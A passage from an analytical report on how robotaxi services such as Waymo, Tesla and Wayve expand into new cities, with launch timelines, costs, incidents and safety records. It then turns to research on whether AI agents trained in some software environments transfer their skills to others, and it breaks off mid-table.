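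The engineers spend these months mostly on validation. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), they compare the software's driving in the new city with a proven baseline, look for anything unique to the city, and adjust the software if necessary. They test any changes on the road and in simulation before releasing them to the fleet. Waymo applies twelve criteria before removing the driver, according to company statements quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). The criteria cover how well the software drives in that city and whether monitoring would catch new risks. Waymo admits that the industry has no agreed way of deciding when to remove the driver.

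The service opens to everyone later, and may add freeways and airports later still. Waymo took its first invited riders in Dallas in February 2026 and had carried nearly 150,000 people by August 4, when it opened the service to everyone. At that point it was still testing driverless cars at the Love Field airport terminals and hadn't begun driverless tests on the city's freeways, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

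Robotaxi services need to prepare separately for bad weather, but preparation in one city can help in others. Waymo (2023) says rain testing in Miami was "instrumental" in allowing driverless service on wet roads in California and Phoenix. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo trained for Denver's winters in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York.

### The launch record

The table lists the metropolitan areas in the order they opened to everyone, with the two that still had waiting lists at the end. A dash marks an uncertain date.

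| Metropolitan area | Testing with staff | Driverless testing | Open to everyone | Months from first testing | Months from driverless testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Nov 2017 | – | Oct 2020 | 35 | – |
| San Francisco | Aug 2021 | Mar 2022 | Jun 2024 | 34 | 27 |
| Los Angeles | – | – | Nov 2024 | – | – |
| Austin | – | – | Mar 2025 | – | – |
| Atlanta | – | – | Jun 2025 | – | – |
| Miami | – | Nov 2025 | Apr 2026 | – | 5 |
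| Orlando | – | about Dec 2025 | Apr 2026 | – | 4 |
| Nashville | – | – | Jun 2026 | – | – |
| Dallas | – | about Dec 2025 | Aug 2026 | – | 8 |
| Houston | – | about Dec 2025 | Aug 2026 | – | 8 |
| San Antonio | – | about Dec 2025 | Oct 2026 | – | 10 |
| San Diego | early 2025 | about Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 | about 21 | 3 |
| Tampa | – | about Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 | – | 3 |
| Denver | Sep 2025 | about Jul 2026 | waiting list from Sep 2026 | 12 | 2 |
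| Las Vegas | early 2025 | about Jul 2026 | waiting list from Sep 2026 | about 20 | 2 |

For Denver and Las Vegas, the months are counted up to the first riders from the waiting list. For Phoenix and San Francisco, the count starts with the car model used to open the service. Google had tested earlier cars in both areas, so those two intervals are minimums.

The time from driverless testing to public service has clearly fallen, from more than two years in San Francisco to between three and ten months in the cities that opened in 2026. San Antonio took the longest of these, partly because Waymo stopped service there for months after a flood. The total time from first testing has probably fallen too, but the evidence is weaker. The clearest recent figure is Denver's 12 months, about a third of the time Phoenix or San Francisco took. San Diego looks slow only because Waymo first went there to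 collect data. Engadget's *Waymo to test its driverless system in ten new cities in 2025* reports that the company was sending about ten staffed vehicles to each city to look for places that would challenge the system.

Waymo says that local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", which would explain the speed of its expansion. It also has more money and staff than it did in 2020 and can prepare several cities at once.

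Some of the remaining delay has nothing to do with driving. *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (Campbell, 2026) reported California's approval on August 14, and San Diego had its first public riders 18 days later. In New York, Waymo's test permits expired in March 2026 and testing ended. A list of launches makes entering a city look easier than it is because it omits places like New York. It also omits foreign cities, where Waymo is moving more slowly. Its cars reached Tokyo in April 2025, according to California Insider's *Waymo Launches First US Freeway Robotaxi Rides in California and Arizona*, but it doesn't plan to open there until 2027.

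In September 2026, Waymo put the number of metropolitan areas it served at 14. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) also lists 14 in its table, though its text gives 13. Las Vegas became the fifteenth two weeks later.

Expanding within a city seems easier than entering one, since the cars, depots and permits are often already in place. Over about a week in late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its service areas in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas initially totaled only about 184 square miles.

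### Teaching the system and running the service

Waymo doesn't publish what it spends to prepare a city, but a rough calculation suggests that the local part of the cost is small. Suppose ten test cars each run two shifts a day for a year, with one specialist per car on each shift, at $100,000 a year per specialist. That comes to $2 million, plus the engineers' time.

The cars for the service cost several times as much. Waymo's modified Jaguar costs $100,000 to $150,000, according to outside estimates from 2024 and 2025. Waymo had about 100 cars in Dallas in September 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that Herger reproduces, so that fleet would have cost $10–15 million. Waymo is now adding a van called the Ojai, which ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) describes as more cost-effective without giving a price.

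Every city also uses software that took years to develop. Google spent $1.1 billion on the project between 2009 and 2015, before it offered the public any driverless rides. Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Waymo, reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller businesses, and the group lost about $4.4 billion in 2024. That loss includes both research and the expense of running cars, so nobody outside the company can say how much went on teaching the system. Preparing Denver was cheap because Waymo had already spent billions of dollars on driving software that mostly worked there, so the $2 million for an extra city could easily mislead.

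Part of the cost of running the service is driving without passengers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes state data for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California, and 47.9% of them had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. That is 1.92 miles driven for every mile with a passenger, compared with 1.70 before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that some of the empty driving was preparation for new territory, in which case that part would be a cost of teaching the system.

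People also help the cars remotely by answering questions and suggesting what to do. They don't steer, and the car can reject their suggestions. In the same quarter, Waymo's California cars received this help 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. The company had about 70 remote agents on duty in March 2026 for about 3,000 cars. At an assumed $30 an hour, keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock would cost about $18 million a year, or $6,000 per car. That is small compared with the cost of the car, though requests have been growing about as fast as miles driven.

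Each city also needs depots where staff can charge, clean and repair the cars. Waymo publishes no cost figures for them. Depots can also lead to disputes with neighbors. Santa Monica banned overnight charging at two Waymo sites after residents complained about noise and light, and the dispute went to court.

### When something unusual happens

School buses have been Waymo's most persistent problem. American drivers must usually stop when a school bus extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars illegally passed Austin school buses 20 times between the start of the 2025 school year and December 1, according to the school district. Waymo finished a software fix in mid-November and issued a recall in December, but the district reported four more violations by mid-January.

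In one of these, on January 12, 2026, the car stopped correctly and asked for remote assistance. The agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off, so it drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The car would have done better without remote assistance, which Koopman had called the "unlikely hero" of rare situations. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, began assessing whether the recall had worked. It said most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after the fix.

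During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stationary Waymo cars blocked intersections until the company suspended the service. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they handled thousands of dark lights that day. But they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote agents, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came too slowly. Waymo said it would give the cars information about outages so that they could act more decisively. Seventy agents may be enough for 3,000 cars with unrelated problems, but if a tenth of the cars stop for the same reason, each agent has more than four waiting.

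Emergency scenes are difficult for robotaxis partly because police and firefighters improvise. In March 2026 a Waymo car in Austin got stuck during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. San Francisco's fire department reported 31 incidents between April 2025 and June 2026. Waymo trains local emergency crews to deal with its cars before each launch. This training may help, but it can't prepare the cars for every way crews might close a street. In October 2026 California passed a law that lets the state fine robotaxi companies for obstructing emergency services.

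Waymo sometimes responds by narrowing the domain again. It opened freeways to riders in November 2025 but closed them in May 2026, after a car sped through a construction zone while police chased it. Freeway rides started to return at the end of July. That November, California ordered Waymo off the freeways after cars drove through another construction zone and one tried to overtake a police car that was slowing traffic. Floods have had similar effects. One swept away a car in San Antonio, which led to a recall and a pause of several months, and in November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service when cars stopped in flooded streets. Experience with rain in Miami evidently hadn't prepared the software well enough for floods.

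Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, never recovered from one such failure. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, after which pulling over is usually sensible. Like MYCIN's advice about cholera, the response would have been reasonable in a different case. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and said the company had withheld video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

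Even very unusual accidents recur as fleets grow. The Cruise crash was one, and something similar happened in Dallas in August 2026. An SUV hit a man and threw him 30 feet, an empty Waymo car coming the other way struck him, and he died in the hospital.

### Fewer crashes, but not fewer surprises

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless very good. The company reports that across 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, published its own comparison for 2021 to 2024, which found 81% fewer crashes with injuries or deaths, although many of Waymo's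 cars had nobody inside to be injured.

Both comparisons provide little evidence about new cities. Waymo's covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and the insurers' study covers Arizona, California and Texas before most of the recent launches. Both also count only crashes, so they leave out incidents where a car blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

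The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car was killed. The human death rate includes crashes like that, so a fair comparison has to count it. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

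So Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still behave worse around school buses than almost any human driver. Most crashes happen in ordinary traffic, where the cars have had a lot of practice and never get tired or drunk.

### What counts as a new city in an office

A robotaxi service entering a new city is most like an AI agent moving to a new company that uses software the agent already knows. The roads, signs and vehicles are nearly the same as in the last city, and the engineers look for the few things that differ. Similarly, an agent trained on Slack and Excel could move to another company and need to learn only its approval rules and file names. A new software system is a bigger change, more like having to drive in snow or on the left in London.

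Companies probably differ from each other more than cities do, though. Traffic law is public and fairly uniform, whereas a company's rule about who can approve a refund may be unwritten and known to only two managers. Waymo can also map a city by driving around it, but an environment vendor needs permission to see a company's files.

If preparing Denver cost $2 million, that is about $6 for each of the 347,000 people in its service area, but the same preparation for a company of 200 people would cost $10,000 per employee. Waymo's method would therefore suit only large employers, or work that many companies do in almost the same way, and would be far too expensive for the biologist's macrophages.

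On the other hand, an office agent is much cheaper to put to work once it has the skills. It needs no car or depot, and a company can let it draft documents on the first day while an employee checks them. The employee is a bit like the specialist behind the wheel, but doesn't have to react within a second. Asking colleagues for help could still fail the way remote assistance did in San Francisco. If an update to a popular program left thousands of agents stuck, they would all need help at once.

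Robotaxis are least like office agents in how their use is limited. Waymo decides where its cars can go and can withdraw them from a freeway within hours. A general-purpose office agent usually has no such boundary, so a customer can give it a kind of work its developer has never tested, and may not find out until later that the agent couldn't do it.

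## Did end-to-end learning help cars handle situations they had not seen?

Waymo's engineers spend months in each new city looking for anything its software hasn't handled before. Several rivals hope to avoid most of that work by training one large neural network to drive, because they think it will handle unfamiliar streets much as a person does. AI developers rely on a similar assumption when they train a model in many environments and expect it to handle others.

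### A police officer at a red light

Suppose a traffic light is red and a police officer standing under it is waving cars through.

A modular driving system divides driving among separately engineered parts. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects: a red light 30 meters ahead, a person standing in the road, two cars waiting. Prediction estimates where the person and the cars will be over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path, partly by following hand-written rules such as "stop at a red light". If the person is a police officer waving the car through the light, but the list describes the officer only as a pedestrian, the planner can't respond to the wave and the car waits.

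Engineers can fix this by training one detector for uniforms and another for hand signals, then writing a rule that an officer's signal overrides the light. But the officer may be waving at the next lane or greeting a colleague, or the person waving may be a construction worker. Each case needs a new category or exception, and someone has to decide which rule takes priority when two apply, as XCON's engineers did. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the industry's early collections of specialized parts "modular spaghetti" that became unmaintainable at scale.

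An end-to-end driving system replaces these parts with a single trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path or controls. In the simplest kind of training, the network learns from recordings of human drivers. It proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the training software measures how far that path is from the one the driver took. The software then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the distance. If enough recordings show people driving through red lights when an officer waves them on, the network can learn to do the same without anyone defining an officer or a wave.

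If another car usually went first in the recordings of police officers waving drivers through red lights, the network may instead learn to follow any car that goes through a red light. Engineers can't spot this mistake by reading the network's rules, because none are written down. The problem is worse because such recordings are rare. If one recording in 100,000 shows an officer overruling a light, a network that ignores officers will be almost as accurate on average as one that obeys them. Engineers therefore have to search for these recordings and give them extra weight, or simulate the situation. They still have to think of police officers, but they don't have to write rules for interpreting their gestures.

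### Tesla

Tesla replaced most of the rules in its Full Self-Driving software with a neural network in version 12. Elon Musk said at a 2023 demonstration, described by InsideEVs, that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, including some specifically about roundabouts, and that version 12 had "basically none". According to release notes quoted in Torque News' *Tesla FSD Is Now in the Hands of Non-Tesla Employees*, Tesla trained the network for city streets on millions of video clips.

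During the demonstration, the car waited at a roundabout for two other cars to pass, then drove on. At a stop sign, it slowed but crossed the painted line without fully stopping. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of human drivers stop completely. A simple rule would have made the car stop, but a network that imitates people also copies their bad habits.

It is hard to tell how much the change improved Tesla's driving. Fortune (2025) cites crowd-sourced data in which the software drove 40 city miles between critical interventions by the driver, up from 21 in earlier releases. But Tesla had already switched its city driving to an end-to-end network before those earlier releases, so the increase came from later improvements. In November 2026 Tesla claimed that version 15 had reduced critical interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like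 Grand Theft Auto* that the company didn't publish the starting figure. A 25-fold improvement would mean one critical intervention every 1,000 miles if the starting figure was 40 miles, which is nowhere near good enough to remove the driver, or one every 100,000 miles if it was 4,000.

Tesla's driverless service grew slowly at first. Musk had planned 500 robotaxis by the end of 2025. In June 2026, Tesla was offering unsupervised rides across the whole Austin area, but with only about 20 cars, according to 刘 (2026), *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*. Texas had 42 registered Tesla robotaxis and 577 registered Waymo robotaxis at the time. Musk was waiting for version 15 before expanding further.

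Tesla's unsupervised total has since grown much faster, from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On December 2 the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, and a crowd-sourced count put the fleet at over 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida. It wasn't clear whether the 10 million included supervised miles (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

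In *Cybercab Scale-up*, Paxton (2026) sees some evidence that end-to-end learning will let Tesla expand faster than Waymo, because Tesla's driver-assistance software already works in many countries and Wayve has driven in dozens of cities, though both with a human supervisor. Tesla's driverless service still expands area by area. In Houston, it began in April 2026 with about 25 square miles, well away from downtown. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, reports that the zone reached downtown in October, with 34 driverless cars to cover it.

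### Wayve

The British company Wayve has tested its software in far more unfamiliar places. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a tour of 90 cities on three continents in 90 days, using one model under human supervision. Wayve didn't retrain the model for any city or give it detailed maps. The model drove through hairpin bends in the Alps and narrow backstreets in Yokohama.

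Only 14% of the 90 cities, or about 13, were completely new to the model, meaning Wayve had no data for them. Wayve's own test fleet had never driven the system in 62% of the cities, but Wayve had a little data from carmakers or other partners for 47%.

The tour later passed 500 cities, according to a February 2026 Wayve statement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, one of the company's investors. Wayve calls the drives "zero-shot" because it did not fine-tune for any particular city, and its training data come from more than 70 countries. City AM's *Wayve* says the company tests in these cities without first collecting local data, but that claim is too strong for many of the first 90.

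Wayve hasn't published how often its supervisors had to intervene. The first part of the tour included more than 10,000 hours of driving, or about 200,000 miles at an assumed 20 miles per hour. An average American driver would have about a two-in-three chance of driving that far without a police-reported crash. So even a record with no interventions or crashes would have been weak evidence that the model could drive safely by itself.

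Wayve's expansion into the United States, which began in October 2024, gives a better idea of how much local work a learned system needs. At first the model did worse there than in Britain. Its performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, and was close to the British level after 500. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve collected those 500 hours over eight weeks. That is about nine hours a day, roughly what one car could do.

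Training on British and American data together also worked better than training on American data alone. It reduced the model's errors in Germany, which wasn't in the training data, and this is fairly direct evidence of transfer. EVMagz reported that performance in Japan doubled within a month with only 1% local data. But these figures are all relative to a baseline Wayve hasn't disclosed, and the British driving used as the standard was itself supervised.

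Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in London in September 2026. Riders could travel anywhere in the city except to airports, with a licensed driver in every car, according to Wayve (2026). Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the type of license Wayve chose requires a driver, and that no company had finished even the first stage of getting a driverless permit in London. The driver's presence therefore doesn't show that the software needs one. London is one of the places where Wayve collects most of its data, so the service doesn't test how well the software drives somewhere new. Wayve expects its software to reach consumer cars in 2027, again with a driver supervising.

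### Waymo

Waymo has adopted much of end-to-end learning but kept some of the older structure. *EMMA* (2024) describes an early research model that Waymo built on Google's Gemini. The model took camera images and produced a driving path, the surrounding objects and the layout of the road as plain text. One model trained on several of these tasks matched or beat models trained on each separately. Using text let the model draw on what Gemini had learned about the world in training, which might include what a police officer's wave means.

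Waymo's current system gives this kind of model a smaller role, because the company found such models too slow to control a car and not good enough at judging space. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar data to track what is around the car, and a slower network, trained using Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. For example, the slower network can suggest turning around if a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. A third network uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

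Waymo can train these networks together, so an error in the final path can lead to changes in all of them. But the system also produces an explicit list of objects and lanes, which engineers and other programs can inspect. A separate AI system in the car checks all proposed paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that fail.

When a police officer waves the car through a red light, the slower network would interpret the wave, and the car could then propose driving through. The separate check would have to allow this, although it breaks an ordinary traffic law. So Waymo presumably has to account for police officers in that check too, either with an explicit exception or with more training.

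Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that purely end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has published no figures comparing the two approaches, and Axios notes that strict standards protect the company's head start. Waymo's mixed design already carries the public without a supervisor in many cities, which is strong evidence that it works but can't show that a simpler design would fail.

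### More data and larger models

Waymo has also measured how much driving models gain from more data and computing power. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of history to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The prediction error fell as a power law of the computing power used for training, as it does for language models. The larger models also drove better in simulation, although better predictions don't always lead to better driving.

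The best model size grew in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.63. With ten times as much computing power, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on roughly two and a half times as many examples. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more computing power for training on additional data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need this extra data to learn less common kinds of driving.

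These results are encouraging for ordinary traffic but have little bearing on the police officer. The models received only lanes, traffic lights and the position, size and motion of each road user, not camera images. A waving officer and a waiting pedestrian would look almost the same in that format, however many hours of driving the model learned from. The power law also describes average error, which can keep falling while a model gets no better at a particular rare event. It doesn't measure performance in cities missing from the data.

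### Tests in unfamiliar cities

Researchers tested this directly, on a smaller scale, in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026). They trained an end-to-end system, SparseDrive, only on recordings from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. They compared its planned paths with the ones human drivers took and counted how often the plans would have led to a collision. They then repeated the Singapore tests while letting the system adapt to the new data.

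| Place | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate | Collision rate with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

Collisions were 10 to 51 times as common in Singapore, and adaptation removed between 8% and 46% of the increase. The test was severe because cars drive on the left in Singapore and the system had seen only one city. *CityGen* (2026) also describes large drops in performance when driving systems move between cities. It proposes using detailed maps to generate training images in the style of the new city, which helped in several tasks without anyone labeling local recordings.

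Distance from the human path can be a misleading measure, because most driving is simple. *RoCA* (2025) lists results for AD-MLP, a small network that uses the car's own recent motion and no camera images. Its paths averaged 0.66 meters from the human ones, and those of a version of SparseDrive averaged 0.65. On a subset of harder scenes, AD-MLP's collision rate was 1.40%, compared with SparseDrive's 0.31%. A system can evidently get a good average distance without camera images, so improvements in that average may have little to do with unusual situations.

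Training in only one place can also fail badly in simulation. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares three learned systems trained in one of CARLA's simulated towns. In four other towns, they completed an average of only 5.8% to 14.3% of their drives. The system with the lowest success rate collided at about half the speed of the others, so it may have retained some cautious driving but not the ability to finish the route.

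The results are better when a system trains on many places or can practice for the new one. In Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play experiments, more varied road scenes sharply reduced collisions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, driving policies from Singapore did much better in Boston and Pittsburgh after further training for those cities, without any examples of local human driving. The policies still needed adapting to each city, but the researchers used the same reward and training settings for both, and a computer did most of the work.

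### Isolating the effect of learning

The three companies' records can't show how much end-to-end learning contributed, because too much else differed. Tesla changed its software, data and in-car computers over the same few years. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. The companies also publish different measures. Wayve counts cities, Tesla reports a multiple of an unknown intervention rate, and Waymo reports driverless miles and crashes.

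Supervised miles also don't show what a car would have done without the supervisor. If the car hesitates in front of a police officer and the supervisor takes over after two seconds, nobody learns whether it would have gone through, stayed put or swerved. Waymo argues that some of these problems appear only in driverless operation. This is probably right, although Waymo has the most driverless miles and so benefits from the argument.

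A fair test would train a modular system and an end-to-end system on the same recordings, leaving out several whole cities, and then measure how much worse each one drove an identical car in those cities. Suppose the modular system needed a critical intervention every 1,000 miles in the training cities and every 200 miles in the new ones, while the end-to-end system needed one every 5,000 miles in the training cities and every 1,000 miles in the new ones. The end-to-end system would need one-fifth as many interventions in both sets of cities, but its driving would transfer no better, since both systems would need five times as many interventions per mile in the new cities.

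The same researchers could remove every recording of an officer directing traffic from both training sets, then stage that situation on a closed course. They could also measure how many hours of local data each system needed to perform as well in a new area as it did where it was trained. At one intervention per 5,000 miles, observing 100 interventions would take about 500,000 miles of driving, which a large company could do. No one has published a comparison like this.

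The evidence suggests that learned systems quickly become competent in new places. Wayve approached its British standard with weeks of American data rather than years of writing rules for American roads. But it hasn't yet removed the driver from its public service, and Tesla and Waymo still remove drivers one area at a time. According to Waymo (2026), its staff drove tens of thousands of miles by hand in London, and the company used that experience to train the software in a simulated London before letting it drive there with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo's trouble with school buses and floods also shows that a large model and a huge amount of driving don't prepare a car for every rare case, even in familiar cities.

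If office agents follow the same pattern, varied training could soon make them useful at a new company as long as an employee reviews their output. Most of the remaining work at that company would then be finding out which tasks the employee can safely stop reviewing.

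## Do skills learned in training environments carry over to new ones?

A MYCIN rule about streptococci helped only with streptococci. If practice in a copy of Slack makes a model better only at using that copy, developers who buy environments are covering office work piece by piece, as the builders of expert systems tried to do. If the practice also helps with software the model has never used, an environment is useful far beyond the situations it contains. Researchers have tested this by training models in some environments and measuring them in others.

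### Attempts, tasks and environments

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three ways to expand a model's training. Trajectory scaling means having the model make more attempts at the same task, such as building a particular pivot table in Excel. Task scaling means adding new tasks in the same program, such as a budget forecast. Environment scaling means building a different program with its own tools and rules. They argue that only environment scaling prepares a model for changed rules, though their paper contains no experiments. They accept that extra tasks may provide most of the benefit for an agent that will always work in one stable setting.

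To count environments, a developer needs to know when two of them really differ. Zhang and colleagues consider only what the agent can observe. Suppose an agent follows a strategy π for a fixed number of steps in environment *E*, and someone records every observation, action and piece of feedback. Over many runs, each possible record has some probability. The distance between *E* and another environment *E*′ is

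*d*(*E*, *E*′) = the largest value, over all strategies π, of *D*(*P*(record | π, *E*), *P*(record | π, *E*′))

where *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If no strategy reveals a difference, the distance is zero and the environments are the same to the agent, however different their code. Rewriting the Excel copy in another programming language therefore adds nothing, while changing what its buttons do creates a new environment.

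This test identifies duplicates, but not which differences are worth paying for. Renaming a menu could make two sets of records as easy to tell apart as introducing entirely new rules would. Only experiments can show which change teaches a model more.

### The generalization gap

If a developer trains a model in *n* environments and then tests it both there and in new environments from the same source, the generalization gap is

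*G*(*n*) = average score in the *n* training environments − average score in new ones

A model that has memorized its training environments has a large gap. The gap usually shrinks as *n* grows, because memorizing gets harder and habits that work everywhere become more useful. A small gap doesn't by itself show that skills carry over, since a model that fails everywhere also has one.

In 2019, OpenAI researchers measured how well skills carry over using Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. Agents that had practiced on a few hundred levels often did much worse on new levels of the same game. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 practice levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones they had practiced. These agents were small networks that started with no knowledge.

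A language model can need much less variety, at least when only the interface changes. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on office-style tasks while varying the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its record of earlier steps. They wrote three versions of each of five parts of the harness, such as the tools' names and output format, which allows 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter model.

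| Harnesses used in training | Score in the standard harness | Average score in 18 unseen harnesses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% | – |
| 1 | 59.8% | 48.1% | 11.7 points |
| 18 | 59.6% | 58.6% | 1.0 point |

The model trained with one harness scored almost 12 points lower when the harness changed, although it still scored 13 points higher than before training. Training with 18 harnesses removed nearly all of that loss and barely lowered the score with the standard harness. Bai and colleagues chose the 18 so that every pair of versions appeared together equally often. The model then handled full combinations that were not in its training, so in this case it could combine what it had learned separately.

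Gains from training with one harness can also fail to carry over at all. Bai and colleagues tested a smaller Qwen model on professional tasks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which none of the training had used. The model scored 6.8% before training, 5.8% after training with one harness and 14.8% after training with 18. The one-point drop may be chance, but the single-harness training had raised the model's score in the 18 unseen harnesses from 7.2% to 10.2%, and none of that gain appeared in Claude Code.

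### One simulated company

Bai and colleagues changed how the model accessed its tasks but kept the tasks the same. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to different work in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*. They trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, in a single environment that simulates customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts. The environment has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and policies. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the model's pass rate on 150 other tasks from the same company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

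The model also improved on tasks outside the company. Its score on a retail customer service benchmark rose from 68.7% to 76.1%, but that work closely resembles the training. Toolathlon is a harder test of transfer. Its 108 tasks span 32 applications and include managing servers and grading coursework. The model's score on it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, or about seven more tasks.

The model seems to have learned general working habits. It took an average of 33 turns on a Toolathlon task, up from 28, and on the support tasks it was better at doing steps in the right order and applying time limits. It remained weak in the note-taking app Notion, where it passed 8.3% of attempts.

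Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells environments, and they attribute the transfer partly to this environment's realism. They didn't train the model in a simpler environment for comparison, so their results can't show that realism helped. Training on a thousand cheaper tasks that required tools might have produced as much transfer.

### Variety against quantity

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, compared broad and narrow training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,827 environments that an AI agent built, with 4,417 tasks such as planning a three-day trip within a complicated budget. DeepSeek took a version of the model that had learned from examples and trained it with reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on three outside tests of tool use, none of which shared an environment with the training. Reinforcement learning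 on only coding and search tasks didn't improve those scores.

The comparison somewhat favors the invented environments, because the outside tests are more like them than like coding. Both the tests and the invented environments require a model to work out how to use unfamiliar functions. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Many mathematics problems require no tools, so they give a model little practice in recovering from a failed command.

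Narrow training can even make a model worse at other work. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on tasks that used 373 tools for general work, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. They compared the trained model with two specialist models also built from Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Original model | Web-research specialist | Coding specialist | Trained on 373 tools |
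|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research) | 22.4% | 50.0% | 23.2% | 61.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 10.8% | 7.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | 38.4% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 57.3% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 34.0% |
| Toolathlon | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Each specialist scored less than half as high as the original model on patient records. The broadly trained model scored close to the coding specialist on SWE-bench Verified, even though it hadn't trained on any tasks in code repositories. Its gains in medicine and finance are less surprising because it had trained in both fields, though with different tools.

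The specialists also differed in how much they trained and by what method, so Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They gave one model 48,000 worked examples of web research and another 12,000 examples spread over four fields. The model with the smaller, varied set did better on the outside tests. Both models learned by imitating successful attempts. Reinforcement learning also appears to benefit from variety. It added 4.6 points to the average score after training in one field and 5.6 after training in four.

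### Which kind of variety

The most thorough comparison so far comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen models of three sizes and increased the number of attempts, tasks or environments up to 32-fold while holding the other two fixed. They took the negative logarithm of the success rate as the loss and fitted the formula

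loss = *L*∞ + *K* × *D*^(−α)

Here *D* is the number of attempts per task, the number of tasks, or the number of environments, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large *D* became. A larger α means the loss above *L*∞ falls faster as *D* grows. The table gives their values of α for the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool, and what those values imply.

| What the developer adds | α | Cut in removable loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve removable loss |
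|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5-fold |
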